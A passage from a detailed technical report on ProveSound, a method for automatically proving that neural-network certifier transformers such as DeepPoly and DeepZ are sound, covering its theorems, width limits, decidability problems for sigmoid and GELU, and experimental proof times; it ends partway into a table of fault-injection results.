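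Execution uses ConstraintFlow's two sets of rules for running a program, one for actual values and one for unknowns. Singh and colleagues apply both to the same piece of the program and prove that the results agree, a technique called bisimulation. In the modified ReLU transformer, for example, `map(replace_upper)` turns the real bound 3 − 2·n1 into 3 − 2·n1[L]. The symbolic run returns x0 plus two terms, each containing both branches of the sign rule. Substituting 3, −2 and 0 for the coefficients selects one branch per term and leaves 3 − 2·n1[L], as in the real run.

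The general proof is by induction on the structure of the program text. Constants and variables match immediately. For a sum e1 + e2, the induction provides a matching choice of unknowns for e1 and another for e2. The proof can merge these into one choice because they give the same value to every unknown that both parts use. With X in front of Y, there is only one way to match the shared unknowns, as in the example where x1 and x2 both had to be 2. Any unknown created while evaluating one part is new and does not occur in the other.

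The loop `traverse` and the construct `solver`, which calls an external optimiser, need separate treatment. ProveSound represents their results by fresh unknowns instead of computing them. It assumes only that the unknowns satisfy the user's invariant for `traverse`, or a condition on the optimum for `solver`. The real result satisfies the same condition, so some values of the unknowns match it, though others match nothing the real program would compute.

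After these stages, the real run corresponds to one choice of values that satisfies all the assumptions in the solver's query. The solver has proved that no such choice violates P for the new shape, so P holds for the real neuron.

### The two theorems

The soundness theorem covers every ConstraintFlow program that passes the type check. If ProveSound proves that such a program maintains P, then running it on any real network within the width bounds maintains P at every neuron.

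The completeness theorem is the converse, with the added condition that the program contains neither `traverse` nor `solver`. If such a program is well-typed and maintains P on all networks within the bounds, ProveSound can prove that it does.

Completeness matters when a transformer fails the check, because it means the failure comes from a real fault. DeepPoly's standard ReLU transformer contains neither construct, so if a variant of it fails, the variant has a real fault. Even using one unknown to represent a whole expression causes no false alarm. The unknown can take any value, but so can a real bound, since a constant is also a linear expression. DeepPoly's affine transformer uses `traverse`, so a failed check there might only mean that the invariant is too weak. The theorem is also only about the formula that ProveSound generates, and the solver still has to decide that formula.

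Singh and colleagues proved all this by hand. Their appendix works through the program constructs one at a time, and the case for `traverse` alone takes 63 numbered steps. ProveSound replaces a hand proof for each certifier with a single hand proof about the method. This is worthwhile when people keep inventing and modifying certifiers, but a mistake in that proof could affect the verdict on any certifier.

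### What the width bounds limit

Both theorems apply "within the bounds of verification", which are two numbers that the user sets before the check.

| Feature of the real network | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | none | each proof concerns one neuron |
| Total number of neurons | none | the symbolic network contains only those the transformer uses |
| Skip connections | none | the symbolic network assumes nothing about other edges |
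| Inputs to one neuron | n_prev | the symbolic network lists them individually |
| Terms in one expression | n_sym | expansion writes them out individually |

In their experiments, Singh and colleagues set the two numbers equal. They used 2,048 for the main results on affine neurons and tried values from 32 to 8,192. A fully connected layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights. For pooling they used 10, since existing certifiers handle at most 10 neurons at a time in that operation.

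The paper describes n_prev as the largest number of neurons in a layer. In a fully connected network, that is also the number of inputs to a neuron in the next layer. For a convolutional network, the symbolic network needs a much smaller n_prev, because each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels gives each neuron 3·3·64 = 576 inputs, however many neurons the previous layer has.

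The limit on terms can be the tighter one. Full backsubstitution ends with an expression over the network's inputs. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, has 32·32·3 = 3,072 numbers, so in a fully connected network the final expression can have 3,072 terms, which is more than 2,048 but less than 8,192. Skip connections can also lengthen an expression, because partway through backsubstitution it may contain neurons from several layers at once.

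For zonotope certifiers, the number of terms can grow with depth. DeepZ, one of the certifiers in the experiments, introduces a new noise symbol at each ReLU whose input can have either sign, and later neurons accumulate these symbols. In a deep enough network, the number of terms will exceed any fixed n_sym. A proof therefore covers any number of layers only as long as no expression exceeds that bound.

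### Operations with few inputs, and layers narrower than the bound

ReLU has one input, and the addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum of two neurons has two. Singh and colleagues call these primitive operations. The symbolic network for a primitive operation has the same number of inputs as any real instance, so the proof doesn't depend on n_prev. If the transformer also never accesses the terms inside an expression, as in DeepPoly's standard ReLU rule, the proof doesn't depend on n_sym either and has no size limit. The proof for the modified ReLU rule with `map` still depends on n_sym.

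For affine neurons and pooling, the user picks the number of inputs the proof uses. The formal definition matches a symbolic list with a real list only if they have the same length, so a proof for 2,048 inputs needs a further argument to cover narrower layers, such as one whose neurons have three inputs.

For an affine neuron, we can add 2,045 dummy inputs to the real network, each with value 0, all its bounds equal to 0, and a weight of 0. The neuron's value does not change. DeepPoly's bounds don't change either, because each dummy contributes zero times a bound of zero in every round of backsubstitution. The theorem applies to the padded network, so the bounds are also correct for the original.

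A maximum has no weights to set to zero, and a dummy input of 0 could change the result. For example, the maximum of −3 and −1 is −1, but adding a 0 makes it 0. The query also depends explicitly on the width. In the first version of ConstraintFlow, Singh and colleagues encode "l′ is the largest lower bound" for m inputs as two conditions: l′ equals at least one of the m lower bounds, and l′ is at least as large as each of them. Each additional input adds a comparison to both conditions.

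If one input's lower bound is at least as large as every other input's upper bound, DeepPoly's rule for a maximum sets the output equal to that input. Otherwise, the rule uses the largest lower bound and the largest upper bound. A dummy input can be a neuron whose value and bounds all equal some number below every bound of the real inputs. It is never the maximum, and it doesn't change which case applies or what the largest bounds are. So if the real inputs have finite bounds, a proof for ten inputs also covers pools with fewer inputs.

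Adding a copy of a real input would not always work. If a lies between 5 and 6 and b between 0 and 1, the rule concludes that the maximum equals a. With a second neuron that has the same value and bounds as a, neither copy's lower bound of 5 reaches the other's upper bound of 6, so the rule falls back on the less precise case. The check on the longer list would then test a different part of the transformer.

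Padding is less convenient for average pooling because it changes the average. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, but the average of 1, 3 and 0 is 4/3. Since the bound is only ten, one can run the check separately for each width from one to ten.

A proof at one width covers narrower layers only for transformers that padding leaves unchanged. No padding argument works for every program, because ConstraintFlow's `len` function returns the length of a list. Somebody could use it to write an affine rule with a special case for neurons with exactly three inputs. A check with 2,048 inputs would never enter that case, so it would miss a mistake there.

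### Building wide operations from narrow ones

One way around the limit on inputs is to split wide operations into two-input ones. An affine neuron with 5,000 inputs is a chain of two-input multiplications and additions, and a maximum over a pool is a chain of two-input maxima. If the transformers for the primitive operations are sound, so is any composition of them. Hybrid Zonotope, another certifier in the experiments, defines its affine transformer this way, and Singh and colleagues report no separate affine check for it.

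Splitting an operation into small steps can lose precision, because the steps discard relations among the inputs that a rule for the whole operation can use. In the seven-neuron example, adding numeric bounds gave 4 as the upper bound for x7, while backsubstitution gave 3. The simple addition doesn't use the terms inside an expression, so its proof needs neither n_prev nor n_sym, but the proof for DeepPoly's affine rule depends on both. To avoid this loss of precision, Singh and colleagues also check some composite operations directly.

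### What a cutoff theorem would add

A proof for 2,048 inputs doesn't establish that a property holds for 2,049, even if a failure there seems unlikely. A cutoff theorem would prove that if the property holds up to some fixed size, it holds at every size, so checking up to that size would be enough.

*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains such a theorem for a related problem, checking the rewrite rules that compilers use to speed up neural networks. (Charith Mendis co-authored both this paper and ProveSound.) A tensor is an array with some number of axes, called its rank, so a vector has rank 1 and a matrix has rank 2. A rewrite rule replaces one computation on tensors with a faster one, and it should give the same result at every rank.

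Checking a rule only at rank 1 can miss an error, as one of their examples shows. Along each axis, the left side of the rule keeps the first half of the tensor, while the right side keeps every second element. Both sides then set to zero every element whose indices are all at least 1. For the vector (a, b, c, d), the left side selects (a, b) and the right side selects (a, c), and both become (a, 0). For a 4×4 matrix, the element at position (0, 1) of the result is not set to zero, because its first index is 0. It comes from column 1 of the original matrix on the left side and column 2 on the right, so the rule is wrong.

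Arora and colleagues show that in this case a proof for rank 2 covers all higher ranks. They turn any counterexample at a higher rank into one at rank 2 by deleting axes. For example, the two sides can differ at position (0, 0, 1) in a tensor of rank 3. Deleting either of the first two axes leaves (0, 1), where they still differ. Deleting the last axis leaves (0, 0), where they always agree, so the choice of axis matters. The reduction can't go below rank 2, because deleting an axis from (0, 1) leaves (0) or (1), and the two sides agree at both.

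For a general rule, they count the axes that a counterexample might need to keep:

- A condition such as "the index is at least 2 on every axis" fails if it fails on one axis. To keep it false, it is enough to keep one axis where it fails.
- If the rule reads two different values from the same tensor, their positions must stay distinct. It is enough to keep one axis on which they differ.

With m conditions and n distinct reads of one tensor, at most m + n(n − 1)/2 axes must be kept. Any other axis can be removed, so this number (or 1, if it is zero) is a sufficient rank. With several tensors, the contributions of their reads add up. If a rule has several groups of axes with different roles, the theorem requires a check for each combination of ranks up to the groups' bounds.

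Because this count assumes the worst case, it can exceed the true minimum. For example, a rule that merges two padding operations has two conditions and one read, which gives a bound of 2. But one condition implies the other, so rank 1 would be enough.

TensorRight proved that 115 of 175 rules in the XLA compiler's algebraic simplifier hold for every tensor rank and size. Checking a single bounded case was enough for 110 of them. Axis lengths need no cutoff because the solver treats each one as an integer with no upper limit and the tensor as an arbitrary function from positions to values.

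This result does not carry over directly to certifiers. It depends on a language whose operations treat all axes in a group alike, which excludes operations such as reshaping. An affine neuron sums its inputs, so deleting one changes the total. TensorRight also has difficulty with sums of unlimited length. It leaves them unevaluated and tries to show that both sides of a rule add up the same values, using a hint from the user about how the values correspond. This worked for 13 of 17 rules with such operations. A certifier's soundness proof has to show that one sum is at least as large as another, which pairing up equal values does not do.

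For one round of backsubstitution, though, a cutoff is easy to find. The solver must show that replacing each neuron with the appropriate bound never decreases the expression. This holds if each term c·n is at most its replacement, an inequality that involves only one neuron and one coefficient. Proving it for one unknown term proves the claim for sums of any length, because valid inequalities can be added together. A cutoff theorem for at least part of ConstraintFlow therefore looks attainable, although the soundness theorem of Singh and colleagues covers sizes only up to n_prev and n_sym.

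### Bounds on several neurons at once

The method also can't check some more precise certifiers, such as PRIMA (2022), and increasing the width would not change this. These certifiers use constraints on groups of neurons, but in ConstraintFlow each shape belongs to one neuron, and each transformer computes one new shape.

The seven-neuron example shows what they gain. DeepPoly's upper bound of 3 for x5 + x6 is too high because DeepPoly processes the two ReLUs separately, without using the fact that x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2 cannot both be large. Since x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, the absolute values of x3 and x4 add up to at most 2. A ReLU output never exceeds the absolute value of its input, so x5 + x6 is also at most 2.

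The shape of x6 could store this fact as the polyhedral bound x6 ≤ 2 − x5, but the bound is hard to derive. The ReLU transformer for x6 has x4 as its prev and x6 as its curr, with no access to x3 or x5 as partners or to a joint constraint on x3 and x4. A multi-neuron transformer would take x3 and x4 together and produce a joint constraint on x5 and x6.

For multi-neuron shapes, P would have to apply to groups of neurons, and the symbolic network would need several neurons in the role of curr. The inductive step would also have to change, because it assumes that a transformer replaces only one shape. Singh and colleagues list these shapes as future work and expect that ProveSound can handle them once ConstraintFlow can express them.

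## Activation functions the solver cannot decide

ProveSound ends by giving Z3 a formula, so a transformer can pass the check only if Z3 can decide that formula. Z3 can, at least in principle, decide the formulas for ReLU and similar operations. No known method can always decide the formulas for sigmoid, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use), so Singh and colleagues left such functions out of their experiments.

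### Formulas made of polynomials

ReLU consists of two straight lines, but the formula for its transformer isn't linear, because the bounds l and u are unknowns and the upper bound u·(p − l)/(u − l) contains products and quotients of them. The bound fails when c > u·(p − l)/(u − l). Since u − l is positive in this case, we can multiply both sides by it to get the polynomial inequality c·(u − l) > u·(p − l).

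Some activation functions are piecewise polynomials. HardSwish, for example, is 0 below −3, x above 3, and x·(x + 3)/6 in between. Its transformer also leads to a formula in nonlinear real arithmetic, which combines comparisons between polynomials using "and", "or" and "not".

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1940s that this theory is decidable, meaning that some algorithm gives the right answer for every formula after finitely many steps. His method removes unknowns one at a time. For example, "there is an x with x² + b·x + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, which does not contain x. Once the method has removed all the unknowns, only comparisons between known numbers remain.

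Practical solvers build on a later method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins published in the 1970s. It divides the space of unknowns into finitely many cells within which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so testing one point per cell is enough. For example, a formula might require x² − 2 < 0 and x − 1 > 0. The roots −√2, 1 and √2 divide the line into seven cells (three points and four intervals). The test point 1.2 satisfies both conditions, so the formula is satisfiable.

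With more unknowns, the method first computes polynomials with one fewer unknown, whose zeros mark where the arrangement of cells changes. For the circle x² + y² = 1, removing y gives x² − 1, whose roots, −1 and 1, are the x-values where the circle begins and ends. Each such step can roughly square the number of polynomials, so two polynomials can become about 4.3 billion after five steps. Singh and colleagues give this doubly exponential growth as the worst case for their queries.

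The symbolic network for ReLU already has ten unknowns, so the worst case would be infeasible. Z3 usually avoids the worst case by trying values and computing cells only around the ones that fail. Z3 verified DeepPoly's HardSwish transformer in about three seconds.

### Adding the exponential function

The sigmoid function is σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and tanh is a similar fraction. No polynomial equation relates x to σ(x), so Tarski's method doesn't apply to a formula that contains the condition c = σ(p). Tarski asked whether real arithmetic remains decidable when formulas may contain the exponential function, a question known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

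In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied the problem of deciding whether some input makes a given network violate a property. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, so it is decidable but probably slow to solve in the worst case. For networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations, they proved that the problem is decidable if and only if real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable.

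One direction is easy to prove, because an algorithm that decides formulas with exponentials would also verify networks. Each condition y = σ(x) can be rewritten as (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and the other functions have similar translations.

For the other direction, Isac and colleagues start from a hypothetical algorithm that verifies every such network and use it to decide formulas with exponentials. A network can multiply a neuron only by a fixed weight, so they first have to recover ordinary multiplication:

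1. NLReLU(x) is ln(max(0, x) + 1), so ln x = NLReLU(x − 1) when x is at least 1. Between 0 and 1, ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x). At x = 0.5 this is 0 − 1.099 + 0.405 = −0.693, which is correct to within rounding.
2. For positive numbers, c = a·b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. Other signs need separate cases.
3. Logarithms and multiplication together define the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that deciding formulas with this function is enough to decide formulas with the ordinary exponential.

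NLReLU is rare in practice, and Isac and colleagues hope to remove it from the proof. Without it, they have proved only the easy direction. The theorem doesn't cover GELU either. GELU(x) is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. No formula built from arithmetic and exponentials gives Φ exactly.

Checking a certifier runs into the same problem as verifying one network, but more directly, because the formulas already contain multiplication and eˣ = σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)). A solver that could decide every formula made of polynomials and sigmoids could therefore also decide Tarski's question. ProveSound needs to decide only some of these formulas, and individual ones can be easy. For instance, the hand proof for DeepPoly's sigmoid rule doesn't require a general algorithm.

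### An open question

Singh and colleagues write that verification "may become undecidable" for sigmoid and tanh. The hedge is needed because nobody has proved that real arithmetic with exponentials is undecidable.

A larger theory, which contains the sine function and the constants π and log 2 as well as the real exponential function, has been proved undecidable. Because sin(π·x) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer, formulas with sine can express equations about integers, and no algorithm can decide all of those. The real exponential function doesn't oscillate, so it offers no comparable way to pick out the integers.

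Evidence suggests that real arithmetic with exponentials alone added is decidable. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in the 1990s that it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026), a paper on graph neural networks, states the conjecture. Suppose rational multiples of n complex numbers add up to zero only when every multiplier is zero. Then among these numbers and their exponentials, there are at least n that together satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

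An algorithm needs this conjecture, or something like it, to recognise when an expression is exactly zero. Computing enough digits will show that a positive expression is positive, but no number of zeros after the decimal point proves that an expression is zero. The conjecture implies that exact zeros occur only for algebraic reasons, such as e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b, and an algorithm can search for those.

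As of autumn 2026, the theory of the real exponential field was still known to be decidable only under Schanuel's conjecture. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, derived Macintyre and Wilkie's result in a new way but still assumed the conjecture. In October, *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), on decision-making under uncertainty, described the theory's status the same way.

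That paper also solves a special case in which all the exponents are known rational numbers. They have a common denominator D, so every exponential is an integer power of τ = e^(1/D). For example, with D = 6, e^(1/2) is τ³ and e^(2/3) is τ⁴. Replacing τ with an unknown z gives a polynomial formula, which Tarski's method reduces to conditions on z alone. Since τ is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, computing it to enough digits decides every comparison in those conditions when z = τ. This doesn't help with a sigmoid transformer, whose exponents are the unknowns l, p and u.

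### Solving up to a small error

Isac and colleagues point out that the difficulty largely disappears if a small error is acceptable. For a given network with sigmoid or ReLU neurons, finding the largest output up to a tolerance ε is NP-complete.

δ-complete decision procedures apply a similar idea to formulas, and Singh and colleagues propose them as a future extension of ProveSound. Gao, Avigad and Clarke described them in 2012, and dReal is a solver of this kind. The user supplies a formula and a small positive number δ, and gets one of two answers:

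- "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution. This answer is exact.
- "δ-sat" means that a weakened formula has a solution. The weakened formula allows every condition to fail by up to δ, so t > 0 becomes t > −δ.

If the formula has no solution but the weakened one does, the procedure may give either answer. It therefore never has to decide whether an expression is exactly zero. It can start with a box that contains all permitted values of the unknowns, compute a range for each expression over the box, and discard the box if some condition cannot hold there. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats these steps on the pieces until they are small enough. The unknowns must have bounded ranges for this to terminate.

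In a soundness check, an "unsat" answer proves the bound, and that answer is exact. If the solver returns "δ-sat", one can evaluate the function at the reported point to see if the violation is real.

However, the best bounds are the hardest to prove this way. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had language models write transformers, including one for sigmoid. When all inputs are positive, its upper bound is the line 0.25·x + 0.5, which touches the sigmoid curve at x = 0. A violation would need

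σ(x) − (0.25·x + 0.5) > 0,

and no positive x satisfies this. The weakened condition is σ(x) − (0.25·x + 0.5) > −δ, and it holds near x = 0 for every positive δ. With δ = 0.001, x = 0.1 is already enough, because the line is only about 0.00002 above the curve there. Making δ smaller moves the false alarm closer to zero but never removes it. A procedure may still answer "unsat", but nothing guarantees it, and rounding in the computed ranges makes it unlikely.

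This affects most of the precise bounds. A secant, the straight line through two points of a curve, meets the curve at both points, and the sigmoid reaches a numeric upper bound of σ(u) when the input equals u. Even the bound σ(x) < 1 fails the weakened test with δ = 0.001 once x exceeds about 6.9, although the sigmoid never reaches 1.

Loosening the transformer fixes this. If the line is 0.25·x + 0.501, there is always a gap of at least 0.001, and a small enough δ guarantees that the solver returns "unsat" over any bounded range. The certifier loses a little precision at each neuron, and very large inputs need a separate argument. According to Gu and colleagues, the tool LinSyn already uses a solver of this type, dReal, to check the linear bounds it finds for activation functions.

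### Replacing the function by bounds

Another option is to keep Z3 and replace c = σ(p), which contains an exponential, with polynomial conditions on c that σ(p) is known to satisfy. These conditions can differ between intervals. If Z3 returns "unsat", no value of c that meets the conditions produces a violation, so the true value doesn't either. If it returns "sat", the violation may occur only for values of c other than σ(p), and tighter conditions might rule it out.

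For the sigmoid transformer of Gu and colleagues, a few conditions are enough:

- σ(x) lies between 0 and 1.
- For positive x, σ(x) lies between 0.5 and 0.25·x + 0.5. For negative x, it lies between 0.25·x + 0.5 and 0.5.
- If x ≤ y, then σ(x) ≤ σ(y).

The last condition justifies the numeric bounds σ(l) and σ(u). Separate bounds on each value would not be enough, because they don't relate σ(p) to σ(u). Unlike a δ-complete procedure, this method can handle a line that touches the curve, because Z3 compares polynomials exactly.

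Someone still has to prove the conditions, but each concerns one function of one variable, and every certifier can reuse the proof. If a condition is false, Z3 may accept an unsound transformer.

This is different from using a piecewise-linear function in the network itself. HardSigmoid, for example, is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and a straight line in between. It equals 1 at x = 3, where the sigmoid is about 0.953, so a proof for one doesn't apply to the other.

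### Rules that no solver has checked

The ProveSound paper includes DeepPoly transformers for sigmoid and tanh in an appendix to show that ConstraintFlow can express them. Singh and colleagues don't claim to have verified this code, and it is unsound as printed. It gives the derivative of the sigmoid as 1 − σ(x) instead of the correct σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)).

When l is negative, the lower bound is a line that starts at σ(l), and its slope is the smaller of the derivatives at l and u. For l = −1 and u = 1, the printed formula gives a slope of 0.269, so at x = 1 the line reaches 0.269 + 2·0.269 = 0.807, above the true value of 0.731. With the correct slope of 0.197, the line reaches 0.662, below the true value.

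The tanh code uses the sigmoid's slopes for its lower bound. For inputs from 3 to 4, that bound rises to about 1.02, although tanh is always less than 1.

Gu and colleagues did verify their transformers for sigmoid, GELU and ELU (another smooth activation function), but by hand, because Z3 could not check them. They describe the GELU rule in a figure caption:

| Input range | L | U |
|---|---|---|
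| l < u < 0 | 0.5·x | 0 |
| 0 < l < u | 0.5·x | x |
| l < 0 < u | 0.5·x | secant from l to u |

All the linear bounds are correct. Φ(x) is below 1/2 for negative x and above 1/2 for positive x, so x·Φ(x) is always at least 0.5·x. It is also at most 0 for negative x and at most x for positive x.

The secant lies on or above GELU between l and u. At x = 0 its height is −l·u·(Φ(u) − Φ(l))/(u − l), which is positive because l < 0 < u and Φ is increasing. Between l and 0, the secant therefore lies on or above the line Φ(l)·x, which joins its left end to the origin. Since x is negative and Φ(l) ≤ Φ(x), Φ(l)·x is at least Φ(x)·x, the value of GELU. The same argument works between 0 and u.

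The numeric bounds are wrong. The caption describes GELU as monotonic and gives GELU(l) and GELU(u) as the lower and upper bounds, but GELU falls to a minimum of about −0.170 near x = −0.75 before it rises.

| Inputs | Range according to the caption | True range |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −0.5 | −0.046 to −0.154 | −0.170 to −0.046 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.159 to 0 | −0.170 to 0 |
| −2 to 1 | −0.046 to 0.841 | −0.170 to 0.841 |
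| −0.5 to 1 | −0.154 to 0.841 | −0.154 to 0.841 |

For inputs from −2 to −0.5, the lower bound is above the upper bound, so no value satisfies both. An implementation could catch that with a simple test. The output ranges for inputs from −1 to 0 and from −2 to 1 look plausible but leave out values that GELU takes. The paper prints code for several other operations but not for GELU, so the code behind the experiments may differ from the caption. The ELU and sigmoid rules don't have this problem, because both functions are monotonic, unlike GELU.

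Z3 could have helped here if the formula had placed conditions on Φ instead of GELU. The formula would contain unknowns for Φ(l), Φ(p) and Φ(u), constrained only to lie between 0 and 1, increase in that order, and be below or above 1/2 depending on the sign of the input. The proofs of the linear bounds above need only these conditions. The conditions don't imply GELU(l) ≤ GELU(p), so a check of the numeric bounds would return "sat". With the false condition that GELU is monotonic, the same check would have passed.

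The repair is to use −0.17 as the lower bound and the larger of GELU(l) and GELU(u) as the upper bound for ranges that include negative inputs. HardSwish has a similar dip, with a minimum of −3/8 at x = −1.5. DeepPoly's rule for HardSwish in the ProveSound paper uses −3/8 as the lower bound for every input range that reaches the curved part, and Z3 verified this rule.

The error in the caption would not necessarily lead to a false certificate. Full backsubstitution uses numeric bounds only for the input neurons, so in a network that alternates affine and GELU layers, the wrong numbers never affect the output bounds. They do affect them if the certifier stops backsubstitution at a GELU layer to save time. For a GELU neuron whose input ranges from −2 to −0.5, the certifier would then use −0.046 as the neuron's smallest possible value. It could certify that an output equal to this neuron stays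 above −0.1, although an input of −0.5 gives −0.154.

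## Which certifiers have been checked, and at what cost

Singh and colleagues wrote ConstraintFlow specifications for six kinds of published certifier. For each kind, they report proofs for the operations that Z3 can decide, within the width bounds. Each proof covers one operation in one certifier. ProveSound took about 80 minutes to complete the 50 proofs in the main experiment, including generating the formulas, on an Intel i9 laptop processor with 64 GB of memory.

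DeepPoly, DeepZ and Vegas appear earlier in this report. CROWN shares a row with DeepPoly in the results because the same specification covers both. IBP (interval bound propagation) is the simplest of the six and keeps only a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. RefineZono adds explicit constraints to a zonotope and uses an external optimiser to compute its numeric bounds. Hybrid Zonotope gives each neuron a zonotope plus a separate error term.

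The table gives the proof times in seconds. The primitive operations are ReLU and the addition, multiplication, maximum and minimum of two neurons.

| Certifier | Primitive operations | Affine, 2,048 inputs | MaxPool, 10 inputs | MinPool, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly / CROWN | 0.1 to 2.8 | 890 | 197 | 195 |
| Vegas, backward pass | 0.1 to 0.6 | 25 | – | – |
| DeepZ | 0.1 to 0.7 | 855 | 365 | 293 |
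| RefineZono | 0.1 to 17.2 | 330 | 376 | 309 |
| IBP | 0.1 to 1.2 | 541 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 0.3 to 1.0 | – | 10.6 | 10.6 |

Vegas has no published backward rules for pooling, and its forward pass is the same as DeepPoly's. Checking average pooling takes less than half a second in every case except Hybrid Zonotope, where it takes 11.5 seconds.

Singh and colleagues say ProveSound verifies the primitive operations "in fractions of a second". That is true of 21 of the 30 proofs, and 29 finish within three seconds. The remaining proof, for multiplication in RefineZono, takes 17.2 seconds, and they don't explain why.

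A developer verifies each transformer once, however many networks the certifier later runs on. If DeepPoly's ReLU rule changes, the developer only has to repeat the ReLU proof, which takes about two seconds.

### Why some proofs take minutes

The affine proofs are slow mainly because they involve so many inputs. In DeepPoly, each input adds a value, four shape fields and a weight, so 2,048 inputs produce about 12,000 unknowns before any expansion. The affine proof takes nine minutes even for IBP, which uses only two numbers per neuron.

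DeepPoly's affine rule is the slowest because it also contains the loop `traverse`. ProveSound must send Z3 extra queries to check that the user's invariant holds before the loop and still holds after each pass. In 2024, Singh and colleagues reported 1,773 seconds for the same proof on the same model of processor, so the time has halved. Vegas's backward affine rule takes only 25 seconds. Its specification leaves the linear bounds unchanged and gets the numeric ones from an external optimiser, so ProveSound only has to work from its assumptions about the optimiser's output.

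The zonotope certifiers are slow on pooling for a different reason. Their property P requires that some choice of noise symbols between −1 and 1 produces the neuron's value. If the zonotope is 3 + 2·ε, the value 2 satisfies P because ε = −0.5 produces it, but the value 6 does not because it would need ε = 1.5. To refute soundness, Z3 must find a neuron value that no choice of noise symbols can produce. The formula therefore includes a condition on all noise symbols, which makes it harder to solve than a plain search for values. IBP has no such condition, and its MaxPool proof takes four seconds.

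The time for an affine proof depends on the layer's width. Singh and colleagues measured widths up to 8,192 inputs and suggest extrapolating from these measurements to estimate the time for wider layers. At 8,192 inputs, the proof for DeepPoly has roughly 49,000 unknowns. In the worst case, solving time for these formulas grows doubly exponentially, which would make even a few dozen unknowns infeasible, so Z3 is evidently much faster here than the worst case.

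### Specifications that differ from the original certifier

Each name in the table refers to a specification, which may be simpler than the certifier it is named after. For example, when a ReLU's input can have either sign, the original DeepZ keeps a multiple of the input's zonotope and adds one new noise symbol. The specification in the appendix drops the input's zonotope and describes the output as u/2 + (u/2)·ε, where ε is a new noise symbol.

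Suppose the input is x = ε1, which lies between −1 and 1. The original DeepZ rule for ReLU represents the output as 0.25 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.25·ε2, while the specification represents it as 0.5 + 0.5·ε2. If a later neuron subtracts half the input from the output, the original rule gives a range from 0 to 0.5, because the ε1 terms cancel, and the specification gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5. Both rules are sound, but the half-second proof in the experiments covers the specification's simpler rule, so it doesn't verify the ReLU rule in the original DeepZ.

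### New operations

Singh and colleagues also wrote transformers for five operations that, they say, existing certifiers did not support:

- ReLU6 is a ReLU that stops rising at 6.
- Abs is the absolute value.
- HardTanh returns its input, cut off at −1 and 1.
- HardSigmoid and HardSwish are the piecewise functions from the discussion of activation functions.

With six certifiers this makes 30 proofs, and they took between 0.2 and 5.3 seconds each. The slowest was DeepPoly's rule for Abs.

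A proof of soundness doesn't mean that a rule is any good, and DeepPoly's HardSwish rule illustrates this. When the input's lower bound l is below −3 and its upper bound u is above 0, the printed linear upper bound is

HardSwish(u)·(x − l).

For l = −4 and u = 4, this bound is 4·(x + 4), which reaches 32 at x = 4, where HardSwish is 4. Dividing by u − l would give (x + 4)/2, the line through HardSwish's values at the two ends of the range, which is also sound and equals 4 at x = 4. Somebody probably forgot the division. The same expression appears in several of the printed certifiers, and a soundness check cannot detect the mistake because it only makes the bound looser. The numeric bound u is still correct and tight, so the mistake only reduces precision when backsubstituting through such neurons.

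### New certifier designs

REUSE Cert formalises a shortcut from an existing implementation of DeepPoly. Full backsubstitution repeats a lot of work because it traces every layer's bounds through the same earlier layers. REUSE Cert stores the bounds it has already computed in two extra fields of the shape, Lc and Uc, and adds two inequalities for them to the property P. The affine rule is meant to try the stored bounds first and use `traverse` if the result is too imprecise.

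SymPoly deals with the choice of the lower bound λ·prev for a ReLU whose input can have either sign. Most certifiers pick λ = 0 or λ = 1 by a rule of thumb. SymPoly leaves the choice open by writing the bound as

curr[L] = (1 + ε)/2 · prev,

where ε is a noise symbol. As ε goes from −1 to 1, the coefficient goes from 0 to 1, so a single proof covers the whole family of bounds. A related certifier, α-CROWN, picks the coefficient for each neuron by gradient descent. A proof for every permitted coefficient means that such a search can't make the bound unsound, whatever value it ends on.

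PolyZ combines DeepPoly and DeepZ. Its shape has five fields, the four from DeepPoly and a zonotope. For an affine neuron, each method gives a lower and an upper bound, and PolyZ keeps the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. If DeepPoly gives a range from 0 to 3 and the zonotope gives a range from −1 to 2, PolyZ records 0 and 2.

Singh and colleagues report that ProveSound verified all three designs. They give no separate times for PolyZ and say only that SymPoly's times resemble DeepPoly's. They list times for REUSE Cert and for BALANCE Cert, a DeepPoly variant that stops backsubstitution early, but the same 18 numbers appear in one table under affine, MaxPool and ReLU and in another under ReLU6, Abs and HardSigmoid, which indicates an error. An affine proof in two or three seconds would also be surprising when DeepPoly's takes 890 seconds, so these times are better left out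 of comparisons.

### Tests with inserted faults

To see whether ProveSound rejects wrong transformers, Singh and colleagues damaged their own specifications. A program made random changes of four kinds:

- It swapped an operation for a similar one, such as + for − or max for min.
- It swapped a field of the shape for another of the same type, such as `curr[l]` for `curr[u]`.
- It replaced a function call with a call to another function that takes the same arguments.
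- It swapped `prev` and `curr` where `prev` is a single neuron.

ProveSound found the faults in all the reported operations. This took at most 1.4 seconds for primitive operations. The times for wide operations differ a great deal between the two versions of the work. All times are in seconds.

| Transformer | Proof, 2024 | Fault, 2024 | Proof, 2025 | Fault, 2025 |
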